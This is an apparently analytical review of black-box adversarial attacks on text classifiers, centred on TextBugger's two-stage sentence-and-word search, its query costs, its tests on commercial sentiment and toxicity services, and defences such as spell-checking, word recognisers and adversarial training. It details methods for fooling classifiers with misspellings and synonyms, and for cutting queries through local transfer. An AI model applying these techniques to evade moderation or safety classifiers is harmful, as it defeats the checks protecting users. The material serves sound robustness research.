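It is unclear how often context matters. Täckström and McDonald built a model that used neighbouring sentences and the label of the whole review. It made 13% fewer errors in labelling sentences than their machine-learning baselines, which labelled each sentence separately. This suggests that context helps with a minority of sentences, but the baselines also differed from the model in other ways.

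Other researchers have defined the two tests with less artificial texts. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) changes many combinations of words instead of deleting one. It defines a word's necessity as the share of cases in which changing the word changes the prediction, and its sufficiency as the share in which the prediction stays the same when other words change. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), "the movie is brilliant" counts as sufficient for a positive label because adding it to a negative review would probably raise the sentiment score. The first paper tests a word in several contexts and the second tests a phrase in a review of the opposite sentiment, whereas TextBugger tests a sentence by itself. An attacker would need more queries to use either of these tests.

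Another improvement, which needs fewer queries, is to send each sentence alone and then send the review without that sentence. This adds 12 queries for a review with 12 sentences. In the example above, it would have shown that the sentence about the cold cinema had little effect on the review's score, before the attacker wasted edits on it.

### When no sentence carries the label

A review can be negative even if the classifier labels none of its sentences negative. Step 3 then removes every sentence, and the printed algorithm stops without trying an edit. By then it has used 13 queries on a 12-sentence review.

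The Täckström and McDonald figures suggest that this is rare for a review of ordinary length. It should be more common in reviews of two or three sentences, and on services that have a "neutral" label. *Why do you think that?* (2020) provides some further evidence. It tested a model that had to base its answer on one sentence, without human guidance on which to pick. On film reviews the model scored 53.3, against 86.0 to 92.0 for models that could use more of the text. On a fact-checking dataset, where one sentence of evidence often settles a claim, the same kind of model scored 90.1. The film result varied by about 14 points between runs, so unstable training may explain some of the gap.

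If the list is empty, an attacker can fall back on flat ranking. An attacker who sees only labels can test sentences in combination. Saxena's TextDecepter does this by searching for sentences that change the label only as part of a group.

### Counting the queries

The saving from the sentence stage depends on a few quantities. Let a text have n sentences of L words each. The attacker searches m of the sentences, edits r words in total and tries B altered versions of each edited word. Flat ranking needs one query for the original text, one for each word and B for each edit:

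1 + nL + Br

The two-stage search needs one query for the original text, one for each sentence, one for each word in the sentences it searches and B for each edit:

1 + n + mL + Br

The 216-word example review has 12 sentences of 18 words. With ten edited words and five versions of each, flat ranking takes 1 + 216 + 50 = 267 queries. A two-stage search that covers two sentences takes 1 + 12 + 36 + 50 = 99. The saving shrinks by 18 queries with each further sentence:

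| Sentences searched (m) | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 99 |
| 7 | 189 |
| 11 | 261 |
| 12 | 279 |

If the attacker has to search all 12 sentences, the two-stage search uses 12 more queries than flat ranking. In general, it uses fewer queries when m is less than n − n/L, which is about 11.3 for this review. Searching the seven or so negative sentences suggested by Täckström and McDonald's data would still save 78 queries.

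These totals assume that all sentences have the same length, that the attacker ranks each word only once, and that every edited word has five versions. Under Li and colleagues' length limits, most words have at most four versions, but an attacker who tried all five neighbouring words separately would need up to nine. With nine versions, the totals become 307 for flat ranking and 139 for the two-stage search with two sentences. The difference stays at 168 because the replacement step adds the same number to both totals.

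The case with two sentences and ten edits also does not follow the printed algorithm, which finishes one sentence before it starts the next. The first sentence has 18 words, so all ten edits would fall within it, for a total of 81 queries. To reach the second sentence, the algorithm would have to edit at least 19 words, for a total of at least 144 queries. The figure of 99 is for a search that ranks the 36 words of the top two sentences together and edits the ten highest-ranked words.

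Assuming that both searches edit the same number of words favours the two-stage search. Flat ranking can choose the ten best words in the whole review, while the two-stage search has to find its ten in two sentences, so it may need more edits to change the label. Even if it edited all 36 words in those sentences, it would use 1 + 12 + 36 + 180 = 229 queries, still fewer than the flat search's 267. The similarity condition is the tighter limit, since changing every word in two sentences may push the similarity score below 0.8. The two-stage search can therefore save queries but succeed less often. Li and colleagues' comparison with DeepWordBug on commercial services cannot isolate this effect, because the two attacks also choose their edits differently.

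### Is the cost "sub-linear to the text length"?

Li and colleagues claim that TextBugger has "computational complexity sub-linear to the text length". A quantity is sub-linear in text length if the amount per word approaches zero as texts get longer. The claim cannot be right about total computation, because the classifier has to process every word at least once. It is more plausible about the number of queries.

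Let W be the number of words in the text, so that n = W/L. The two-stage search then takes

1 + W/L + mL + Br

queries. If sentences stay the same length and m, B and r are fixed, this is a straight line with slope 1/L. With 18-word sentences, every additional 18 words add one query. Flat ranking adds 18. The two-stage search grows much more slowly, but its growth is still linear.

| Words in the review | Flat ranking | Two-stage search | Two-stage queries per word |
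|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 267 | 99 | 0.46 |
| 432 | 483 | 111 | 0.26 |
| 2,160 | 2,211 | 207 | 0.10 |
| 21,600 | 21,651 | 1,287 | 0.06 |

The last column levels off at 1/18, or about 0.056, rather than approaching zero. Because it falls quickly at first, growth can look sub-linear over the lengths of ordinary reviews.

Holding m and r fixed is also a generous assumption. A longer review probably has more sentences that support its label, and the attacker may have to edit more of them. If m and r both grew in proportion to the length, the slope would be about 0.45, made up of 1/18 for scoring sentences, 1/6 for ranking words and 50/216 for the edits. Flat ranking would then have a slope of 1.23.

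Li and colleagues timed attacks on three commercial services with texts of up to 200 words, but they gave no derivation. On Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the time generally rose with length, which they attributed to the extra work of finding important sentences (the W/L term). On IBM Watson, it rose up to about 60 words and then fluctuated. The number of edited words also tended to rise with length on Azure and Watson but hardly changed on Google. These results don't support a sub-linear rate, because 200 words is too short a range to distinguish such a rate from a line with a gentle slope, and running times also depend on how quickly each service answers.

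### Blocks instead of sentences

A two-stage search can have a sub-linear query count if the first-stage units get longer as the text does. Suppose the attacker wants to find one important word in a text of W words. They divide the text into blocks of b words, score the blocks, and then score every word in the best block. This takes W/b + b queries, not counting the query for the original text.

Shorter blocks increase the first term but reduce the second. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens when b is the square root of W, and the total is then 2√W. For 216 words, the square root is about 14.7, so blocks of 14 or 15 words take about 29 queries. Ordinary sentences of 18 words take 12 + 18 = 30. The sentence stage is therefore close to the best two-stage search for a review of this length, because 18 is not far from the square root of 216.

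The gap widens in longer texts. A 2,160-word review needs 120 + 18 = 138 queries when split into sentences, but about 93 when split into blocks of 46 or 47 words (two or three sentences each). At 21,600 words, the totals are 1,218 and 294. Searching m blocks instead of one changes the best block length to √(W/m) and the total to 2√(mW). For the 216-word example review, searching two blocks takes about 42 queries, compared with 12 + 36 = 48 for two sentences. The total grows sub-linearly with text length only as long as m doesn't increase in proportion to the length.

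These counts assume that the best word is in the best block. A block that starts or ends mid-sentence can separate "not" from "good", and the resulting score may lead the attacker to choose the wrong block. In a long text, the attacker can avoid this by grouping whole sentences into blocks of roughly the right length. Splitting the chosen block again, as some later attacks do, can further reduce the number of queries.

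## 2018 to 2019: TextBugger's tests on commercial services

Li and colleagues tested the black-box version of TextBugger on ten sentiment classifiers. Nine were online services, including those of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and the tenth was fastText, a pretrained model from Facebook. The texts were IMDB film reviews and much shorter snippets of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which averaged 32 words. For comparison, the researchers also ran DeepWordBug, set to misspell 10% of the words in each text. The table gives the IMDB results for seven of the ten classifiers.

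| Service or model | TextBugger: success | Seconds per text | Words changed | DeepWordBug: success | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100.0% | 4.6 | 1.2% | 68.1% | 44 |
| Microsoft Azure | 100.0% | 23 | 5.7% | 56.3% | 182 |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 99 | 8.6% | 34.5% | 691 |
| TheySay | 94.3% | 134 | 4.1% | 9.5% | 889 |
| fastText | 85.4% | 0.03 | 5.0% | 67.0% | 0.14 |
| Google | 70.1% | 33 | 1.9% | 43.6% | 267 |
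| Mashape | 65.7% | 117 | 6.1% | 31.1% | 586 |

TextBugger did better than DeepWordBug on all ten services. On IMDB reviews, its success rate averaged 89%, against 51% for DeepWordBug, and on the snippets the averages were 90% and 63%. It changed between 3 and 19 words in an average IMDB review and one or two in a snippet. (For Microsoft's service, the share of a snippet's words changed is 7% in the paper's prose but 4.2% in its table.) On five toxicity detectors, TextBugger succeeded on 58% to 82% of the Wikipedia comments tested, and DeepWordBug on 9% to 79%.

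Li and colleagues do not report how many reviews they sent to each service. They probably used a sample of the 25,000 test reviews, because DeepWordBug would have needed more than eight months to process them all one by one on TheySay. Without the sample size, it is hard to judge how much a 100% success rate means.

In one published example, Amazon's service rated a review 100% negative, then 89% positive after three words were changed to "Unf0rtunately", "terrib1e" and "wea k". The first two are in one sentence and the third is in another, and no other words in either sentence were changed. The printed algorithm would have edited every word of one sentence before starting on the next, so the program that produced this example probably worked differently.

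### Seconds instead of queries

DeepWordBug took about 5 to 15 times as long as TextBugger to attack the IMDB reviews. This comparison can't establish whether the sentence stage made TextBugger faster, because Li and colleagues measured seconds rather than queries, and the two attacks differ in more than how they rank words. TextBugger also picks the best of several edits for each word and stops as soon as the label changes, while DeepWordBug does neither.

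The seconds can't be reliably converted into queries, because Li and colleagues do not specify which score DeepWordBug used. If it used flat ranking, it made 217 queries to Google for a 216-word review, at about 1.2 seconds each. At that rate, TextBugger's 33 seconds would have been enough for only 27 queries, but the printed algorithm needs about 50 to score 12 sentences, rank the words of one and edit four of those words. If DeepWordBug used its combined score, it made 431 queries, and the same calculation gives TextBugger 54. That fits much better, but it would mean that the baseline used twice as many queries as flat ranking requires.

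Many of the snippets are a single sentence, so the sentence stage can't save any queries on them. TextBugger was still 2 to 12 times as fast as DeepWordBug on the snippets, so something other than the sentence stage must explain much of its speed. Its median advantage grew with text length, from about 3.5 times on snippets to 6.8 times on full reviews, which is indirect evidence that the sentence stage helps on longer texts.

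One of DeepWordBug's times also looks doubtful. Its 43.98 seconds for an IMDB review on Amazon is identical to its time for a snippet on Azure. It is also only slightly longer than the 39.62 seconds for a snippet on Amazon, though the review has nearly seven times as many words. A copying error could explain both the identical times and the small difference.

A direct test of the sentence stage would run TextBugger once with it and once ranking all words directly, with the same edits and stopping rule, and count the queries. Later comparisons may not help, because the version of TextBugger in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, uses a search that ranks words. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT models from that library. On single sentences from film reviews, DeepWordBug succeeded 81% of the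 time and TextBugger 68%, although TextBugger's texts stayed closer in meaning to the originals. TextBugger had the higher success rate on three of the other four datasets. DeepWordBug's large deficit in 2018 may therefore be partly due to the settings that Li and colleagues chose for it.

### Longer reviews

In their timed tests with texts of up to 200 words, Li and colleagues found that length had little effect on the attack's success rate. On Google and IBM, however, the attack reduced confidence in the original label less for long texts than for short ones.

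The IBM results support one assumption behind the two-stage search. The total length of the sentences that TextBugger edited rose sharply as texts grew to about 60 words, then hardly changed. If the same holds for longer reviews, the attacker searches a roughly fixed number of sentences and only has to score the extra ones. But the results cover one service and texts of up to 200 words, slightly shorter than an average IMDB review.

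Some of the other results also fit poorly with the claim that length matters little. TextBugger's success rate was lower for full reviews than for snippets on Google (70% against 87%) and Mashape (66% against 95%), but higher on fastText (85% against 66%). These gaps aren't visible in the averages for the two datasets, which are similar. They may have causes other than length, since the snippets and reviews also differ in other ways.

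### What readers noticed

To test whether people still understood the altered texts, Li and colleagues recruited 297 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers labelled 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier, with about three people judging each one. They gave 94.9% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered texts. This difference of 0.6 percentage points is much smaller than the 17 points that Dyrmishi and colleagues later found across nine attacks.

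The workers also marked words that looked wrong. They found 30% of the edits and 38% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and replacement words the hardest. They often noticed a zero in place of an "o" but seldom a "1" in place of an "l".

The study supports the claim that readers still give the edited text its original label, but it is weaker evidence that the edits are inconspicuous. If a reader has an independent 30% chance of noticing each edit, they will notice at least one of four edits about 76% of the time. They may not take a misspelling for tampering, since ordinary reviews contain errors too. Readers can also work out whether a long review is favourable from the words the attack left alone, so a correct label does not show that every sentence kept its meaning. The figures combine film reviews with abusive comments, and black-box attacks with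 white-box ones, so there is no separate result for the two-stage search on reviews.

### Correcting the spelling first

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problem in their next versions. The researchers then tried two defences. The first was to pass the altered texts through a context-aware Microsoft spelling checker. On IMDB reviews, this cut TextBugger's success rate from 100% to 21% on Amazon and from 100% to 32% on Azure. Across five services and models, the rate after correction was 21% to 32% on these reviews and 29% to 38% on snippets.

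The large fall on Amazon and Azure was probably due partly to TextBugger's edits there, which were mostly inserted spaces. On IMDB reviews, the checker repaired inserted spaces more easily than any other edit. It corrected fewer than 10% of the replacement words, which are usually spelled correctly.

This test seems to have used finished adversarial texts. A service with a built-in checker would face a harder test, because the attacker's queries would also pass through the checker. If the checker turned "terrib1e" back into "terrible", the confidence score would stay the same, and the replacement step would favour another edit. The search can therefore adapt to the checker even if the attacker doesn't know it exists.

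In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a word recogniser in front of the classifier and tested the defence against an attack that tried every permitted edit. The recogniser was a small neural network. For each word, it received the first letter, the last letter and the letters in between, unordered, and used the rest of the sentence to guess the intended word. When the best version could not identify a word, it substituted a neutral one such as "a".

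Changing a single character lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.3% to 45.8%. The recogniser raised accuracy under attack to 75.0%, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary spelling checker, but lowered accuracy on unaltered text by two percentage points. *NeuSpell* (2020) introduced a set of newer correctors and reports better results in most cases.

The recogniser that made the fewest mistakes was not the best defence. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. It is the number of different outputs the recogniser gives for misspellings of a word, divided by the number of misspellings tried. A recogniser that turns twenty misspellings of "awful" into the same neutral word leaves the attacker with one option. If it passes them on unchanged, a classifier that reads parts of words may respond to each one differently, and the attacker can pick the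 most damaging.

Their attack, however, changed only letters inside a word and left short words alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker ignores such limits. Their attack, Charmer, ranks positions in a text by the effect of putting a space there, then tries other characters at the highest-ranked positions. They ran it against the word recogniser and a second defence, which groups similar spellings and gives the classifier only the group.

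| Rules for the attacker | Success against the word recogniser | Success against grouped spellings |
|---|---|---|
| All five rules | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Characters other than lowercase letters allowed | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| No rules | 100% | 100% |

TextBugger breaks the rule about lowercase letters, since "wea k" contains a space and "terrib1e" a digit. Charmer had a high success rate against the recogniser even under all five rules, but it could make up to ten edits where Pruthi and colleagues had allowed one or two, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Spelling correction stops many simple misspellings, but its success depends heavily on which edits the defender expected.

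A language model can rewrite the whole text instead. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to paraphrase, summarise or translate texts that TextBugger, DeepWordBug and two other attacks had altered. The accuracy of BERT and a related classifier recovered to more than 75%. Rewriting can also deal with odd synonyms, which a spelling checker leaves in place. But the attacks had again finished before the defence began. A service would also have to pay to run a second, larger model on every text.

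Repairing text is also less useful on some other tasks. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested four language models on arithmetic problems and yes-or-no questions with swapped letters. A detector found most of the misspelled words, but repairing them did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and significantly reduced it in one. The result may not apply to sentiment, where a reader can miss several words and still know whether the reviewer liked the film.

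### Training on altered texts

As a second defence, Li and colleagues tried adversarial training on three models of their own, using 2,000 altered texts for each. Afterwards, the models mislabelled between 11% and 28% of altered texts, depending on the model and dataset. Their accuracy on ordinary texts rose or fell by at most about four percentage points.

The figures measure how the retrained models handled altered texts, not how they would handle a new search, which would use the retrained model's scores and might find other weak words. When Pruthi and colleagues attacked BERT again after adversarial training, its accuracy under a one-character attack rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%, because the model had not learned to handle misspellings of words that were new to it.

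Abad Rocamora and colleagues had more success with Charmer, cutting the success rate of one-character attacks from 64% to 20%, possibly because they attacked the model throughout training, whereas Pruthi and colleagues added batches of altered examples. The training lowered accuracy on ordinary text by about five points and gave no protection against TextFooler's synonyms, which still succeeded 95% of the time. A defender who trains against misspellings therefore has to prepare separately for replacement words, and TextBugger can use both.

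### Preparing the text on a local model

An attacker can also train a classifier on their own computer, attack it there as often as they like, and send only the finished text to the service. This works if the text transfers, meaning that it fools a classifier other than the one used to create it. Li and colleagues suggested this method as a way around limits on the number of calls.

TextBugger altered IMDB reviews to fool three local models and then tested them on four commercial services and fastText. Between 14.5% and 31.4% of the reviews transferred, depending on the pair of models, compared with 16.5% to 39.5% of the Rotten Tomatoes snippets. Gao and colleagues had found stronger transfer with DeepWordBug, whose altered texts lowered other models' accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. But their models were all recurrent networks of similar design, and an attacker can't count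 on having a local model that resembles the service's.

Transfer succeeds far less often than a direct search, but it needs very few queries. If an attacker has 20 reviews like the 216-word example and a quarter of the altered versions transfer, testing all 20 takes 20 queries and yields about five successes. A two-stage search at 99 queries per review would take 1,980. The attacker can combine the methods by testing the transferred texts first and running the search only on the 15 reviews that fail, which takes 1,505 queries. The reduction is modest because most reviews still need a search. Transfer is more useful to an attacker who needs only a few successes and doesn't mind which reviews they come from.

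## 2019 to 2023: ranking words alone, and making the ranking cheaper

Most attacks after TextBugger ranked all the words in a text and skipped the sentence stage. Two of them, PWWS and TextFooler, first appeared in 2019 and became common baselines. Both replace words with synonyms instead of misspelling them. A synonym attack may try dozens of candidates for each word, while TextBugger tries five. Ranking then takes a smaller share of the queries, so a sentence stage can save less of the total.

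### PWWS

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), an attack that picks a substitute for every word before deciding which words to change. The substitutes come from WordNet, a database of English synonyms. For the name of a person, place or organisation, PWWS can also use the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the original label. Finding that name requires labelled texts, which an outsider may not have.

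The attack has four steps:

1. Try every substitute for each word w_i in the original text and keep the best, w_i*. Its effect is ΔP_i = F_y(x) − F_y(x with w_i* in place of w_i).
2. Compute the saliency of w_i, written S_i. This is DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score under another name, the fall in confidence when an unknown word takes the place of w_i.
3. Multiply the two: H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / (e^(S_1) + … + e^(S_n)).
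4. Make the chosen substitutions in order, starting with the highest H_i, until the label changes.

Because of the softmax, saliency affects the ranking less than the attack's name suggests. Suppose "dull" has a saliency of 0.15 and its best substitute lowers the score by 0.05. "Slow" has a saliency of 0.01, and its best substitute lowers the score by 0.06. The softmax gives "dull" e^0.14, or about 1.15, times the weight of "slow". Since 1.15 × 0.05 is less than 0.06, "slow" ranks first. In a long review, where most saliencies are close to zero, the order depends almost entirely on how much each substitution lowers the score.

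Those measurements are expensive. With five substitutes per word, the 216-word example review takes 1 + 216 + 1,080 = 1,297 queries before the first edit, while flat ranking with ten edits takes 267 in total. Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with two simpler orders that used the same substitutes. These are their results on IMDB reviews for a convolutional network and a recurrent one:

| Order of edits | Convolutional: accuracy | Words changed | Recurrent: accuracy | Words changed |
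|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.6% | | 84.9% | |
| First word to last | 10.0% | 15.1% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| By saliency | 9.6% | 14.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| PWWS | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Ranking words by saliency alone worked about as well as changing them in order from first to last. PWWS did better than both, and on the convolutional network it changed about a quarter as many words.

### TextFooler

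Jin and colleagues returned to the cheaper deletion score. They added a second term for words whose deletion changes the label from y to another label z. The importance of a word w is:

- F_y(x) − F_y(x without w), if the label stays the same;
- [F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)] + [F_z(x without w) − F_z(x)], if the label changes to z.

With only two labels, the extra term doesn't affect the order. The two confidence scores add up to 1, so z's score rises by exactly as much as y's falls, and the term doubles the importance score of a word that changes the label. Such a word already ranked above every word that doesn't change the label, because the label changes only when y's confidence score falls below 0.5.

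With three labels the term can matter. Suppose a service rates a review "negative, 0.50; neutral, 0.45; positive, 0.05" (the numbers are invented):

| Word deleted | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Deletion score | TextFooler's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "flat" | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Deleting "flat" makes the review neutral, so "flat" moves ahead of "dull" even though deleting it lowers the negative score less than deleting "dull" does. TextFooler's formula does not guarantee that label-changing words come first, as Samanta and Mehta's older formula does. If deleting "flat" gave 0.47 for negative and 0.49 for neutral, "flat" would score 0.07 and "dull" would still rank ahead of it.

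TextFooler drops stop words, common words such as "the" and "when", after the ranking, so the printed algorithm first uses a query on each. In "The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat", that wastes four of the nine ranking queries.

For each remaining word, TextFooler looks up to 50 close neighbours in a set of word embeddings built to keep synonyms together. It discards any that have a different part of speech or change the meaning of the text too much. If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text closest to the original. Otherwise it takes the candidate with the lowest score, if this improves on the current text.

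TextFooler uses most of its queries to test candidate replacement words. An average IMDB review of 215 words took 1,134 queries on BERT, of which about 216, or 19%, were for ranking. The share was about 13% for the 20-word snippets and 20% for news articles of 885 words. On the simpler convolutional network, which took fewer edits to fool, ranking accounted for about 41% of the queries for an IMDB review.

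These shares limit how many queries a sentence stage could save. For the example review, searching two sentences instead of the whole text saves 168 queries, which is 63% of the 267 in the earlier calculation but only 15% of TextFooler's 1,134. Researchers who attacked models on their own computers, where queries are free, had even less reason to keep the stage.

### The TextBugger recipe in TextAttack

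Even the TextAttack library's version of TextBugger omits the sentence stage. TextAttack builds attacks, called recipes, from interchangeable components. The TextBugger recipe uses the search method `GreedyWordSwapWIR(wir_method="delete")`, which ranks all the words by their deletion scores (WIR means "word importance ranking"). None of the components that TextAttack loads for the recipe scores sentences.

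The recipe keeps the similarity threshold of 0.8 and a similar set of edits. It also has a rule against editing stop words, although Li and colleagues chose to edit them.

TextAttack uses the same ranking component for DeepWordBug and, with a setting called "weighted-saliency", for PWWS. Its version of PWWS leaves out the replacement of names because that step requires the full dataset and its labels. According to TextAttack's notes, the component copies TextFooler's search when it replaces words with an unknown-word token, though Jin and colleagues' formula deletes the words.

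A query count for "TextBugger" from this library is therefore the count for an attack that uses TextBugger's edits but ranks words without first ranking sentences. Researchers who use the recipe as a baseline can easily overstate how many queries their own attack saves compared with the original design.

### A benchmark with the same edits for every search

Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the permitted edits. They chose three sets of rules and ran every search under each:

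- **Strictest:** neighbours in the embeddings that TextFooler uses, with a similarity of at least 0.9 both between the two words and between the whole texts.
- **WordNet:** WordNet synonyms, with a sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.9.
- **Loosest:** substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning, with a similarity of at least 0.9 between the whole texts.

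All three sets required substitutes with the same part of speech, left stop words unchanged and allowed one change per word. The attacks targeted BERT and a recurrent network on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 film-review snippets, and BERT alone on 1,000 sentence pairs.

Yoo and colleagues tested several rankings and four slower searches. Greedy search tries every substitute for every word, makes the best single change and repeats. Beam search does the same but carries several of the best texts into the next round. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 60 altered texts, mutates them and combines the more successful ones. Particle swarm search also keeps 60 texts but combines each with the best versions found so far.

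For a text of W words with up to T substitutes per word, the numbers of queries grow roughly as follows:

- ranking: W × T;
- greedy search: W² × T;
- beam search that keeps b texts: b × W² × T;
- genetic algorithm with p texts and g rounds: g × p × T;
- particle swarm search with p texts and g rounds: g × p × W × T.

The number of queries in greedy search grows with the square of the text's length because each round tries substitutes for every word not yet replaced, and a longer text can need more rounds. With five substitutes per word, the first round for the example review takes 1,080 queries, and ten rounds take 10,575. Yoo and colleagues measured query counts and confirmed that they grew in proportion to text length for ranking and with its square for greedy and beam search.

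The table gives the success rates for BERT on Yelp reviews, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search | Strictest rules | WordNet | Loosest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9%, 61 | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7%, 189 | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
| PWWS | 35.3%, 259 | 58.2%, 395 | 95.1%, 1,300 |
| Greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
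| Beam, 8 texts | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

The choice of rules affected the success rate more than the choice of search method. Moving from the strictest to the loosest rules raised the success rate of deletion ranking by 58 percentage points. Under the strictest rules, replacing deletion ranking with particle swarm search raised the success rate by 13.5 points and took 107 times as many queries.

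Yoo and colleagues doubted that PWWS was worth using because greedy search succeeded more often on average and needed fewer queries in 8 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and rules. But PWWS beat greedy search on the long reviews under the loosest rules, with about a third of the queries.

Ranking words by confidence score, after deleting each word or replacing it with an unknown one, also matched or beat ranking by gradient in 12 of the 15 combinations. Yoo and colleagues recommended ranking for long texts and small budgets, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two. They did not test a search that ranks sentences first.

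### When ranking repays its cost

Ranking takes W queries before the attacker has changed anything. It saves T queries for each word that the attacker would otherwise have tried for nothing. If ranking lets the attacker try s fewer words than a random order would, it pays for itself when

T × s > W

For the 216-word example review, s has to be at least 44 with five substitutes per word, but only at least 5 with 50 substitutes per word. Ranking is therefore more worthwhile for an attack like TextFooler, which may try many synonyms, than for one that tries a handful of misspellings.

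In the Yelp experiment with BERT, the random order used fewer queries on average than ranking under all three sets of rules. The comparison slightly overstates this advantage, because the averages cover only successful attacks and the random order probably succeeded on the easier texts. Ranking raised the success rate by 19.6 percentage points under the loosest rules, 3.8 under the strictest and 0.4 with WordNet.

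The order affects success even when queries are unlimited and both searches can eventually reach every word, probably because of the similarity condition. A random order changes more unimportant words, and those changes use up the permitted loss of similarity. Under strict rules, few words have an acceptable substitute, so the attacker tries most words whatever the order.

Ranking also reduces the share of words changed. Among reviews that every search attacked successfully, deletion ranking changed 5.1% of the words under the loosest rules, compared with 7.5% for random order. With WordNet, the figures were 9.4% and 11.2%.

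When the attack fails on a text, both the ranked and random orders have tried every word, but the ranked order has used W extra queries for no benefit. Under the strictest rules, the attack failed on about two thirds of the Yelp reviews. With very small query budgets, the random order did better because it could start editing immediately.

An attacker who does not care which texts succeed may prefer a cruder attack based on random sampling. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack and their own ranked attack on BERT's classification of IMDB reviews. The random attack used 125 queries per review and lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 62.8%, while the ranked attack used 502 and lowered it to 11.7%. If those averages include failed attacks, 1,000 queries produce about 2.5 successes with the random attack and 1.7 with the ranked one. But the random attack changed 10.7%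 of the words instead of 4.2%, so its texts are probably worse.

### Four attempts to save queries

Several researchers tried to keep the benefits of ranking while using fewer queries. *FastWordBug* (Goodman, Lv and Wang, 2020) chooses words by their part of speech. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) uses a different dataset to learn which words matter. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) combines a separate model's score for each word with a small sample of that word's substitutes. BufferSearch keeps the ranking unchanged and reuses the results of earlier replacements.

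| Attack | Compared with | Queries per IMDB review | Queries per short text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWordBug | TextBugger | 552 → 232 | 70 → 62 (news items) |
| Explain2Attack | TextFooler | 981 → 874 | 182 → 184 (film-review snippets) |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | TextFooler | 1,130 → 750 | 113 → 100 (sentence pairs) |
| BufferSearch | TextFooler | 694 → 502 | 145 → 86 (film-review snippets) |

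The first row is for a convolutional network and the others are for BERT. TextFooler's count for an IMDB review ranges from 694 to 1,130 here, so the absolute numbers are comparable only within a row.

### Choosing words by part of speech

Unlike the other later attacks, FastWordBug keeps the sentence stage. It scores each sentence on its own, as TextBugger does, but then picks words from the top-scoring sentences without querying the model.

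Goodman and colleagues first computed the deletion score of every word in 200 sample texts and noted the part of speech of the highest-scoring word in each text. They gave the highest weights to the parts of speech they noted most often. During an attack, FastWordBug tries only words whose part of speech has a weight above a threshold. It tests four misspellings of each word and keeps the best one if it lowers the score.

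The printed formula for the weights looks wrong. It applies a softmax to the raw counts, so a part of speech that leads another by ten texts would get e^10, or about 22,000, times its weight, and one part of speech would get nearly all the weight. Yet in a published example the attack misspells "not", "but", "nor" and "bad", which do not all share a part of speech. The program probably scaled the counts first or used a tiny threshold.

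On IMDB reviews, FastWordBug cut the accuracy of the convolutional network from 87% to 13% with 232 queries per review. TextBugger cut it to 16.5% with 552. But FastWordBug must first learn the weights, and scoring every word in 200 reviews of about 200 words each takes some 40,000 queries. Since it then uses 319 fewer queries per review than TextBugger, its total is lower only after about 126 reviews. None of the other three methods needs as many queries to the target before the attack starts.

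Part of speech is also a crude guide to which words matter, since "awful" and "American" are both adjectives. For a review with 12 sentences, 232 queries are enough to test about 55 words, but the attack could change only 10% of a review's words, or about 20. More than half of the word tests were probably wasted. The saving in queries nearly disappears on short news items, which have few words to skip.

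The same experiments come close to directly testing TextBugger's sentence stage. Goodman and colleagues gave TextBugger and DeepWordBug the same misspellings and the same limit on changed words, and measured queries instead of time. On IMDB reviews, TextBugger used 9% fewer queries than DeepWordBug against the convolutional network and almost the same number against the recurrent one (570 and 571). On news items, which have far fewer sentences to skip, it used 22% to 24% fewer.

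A sentence stage should instead produce larger savings on longer texts. The test is not conclusive, because Goodman and colleagues do not specify which of DeepWordBug's four scores they used or whether both attacks stopped at the same point. Even so, it is a reason not to take the two-stage search's calculated savings for granted.

### Learning importance from another dataset

Explain2Attack replaces the ranking queries with a neural network on the attacker's own computer. The attacker needs a labelled dataset for a similar task, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on a film-review classifier.

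Two networks train together on this data. The first, called the selector, picks a fixed number of words from each text, and the second predicts the label from those words alone, so the selector learns to pick informative ones. The attacker then discards the second network and ranks words by the selector's scores. Ranking a new text takes no queries, whatever its length. The attack then replaces words using TextFooler's method.

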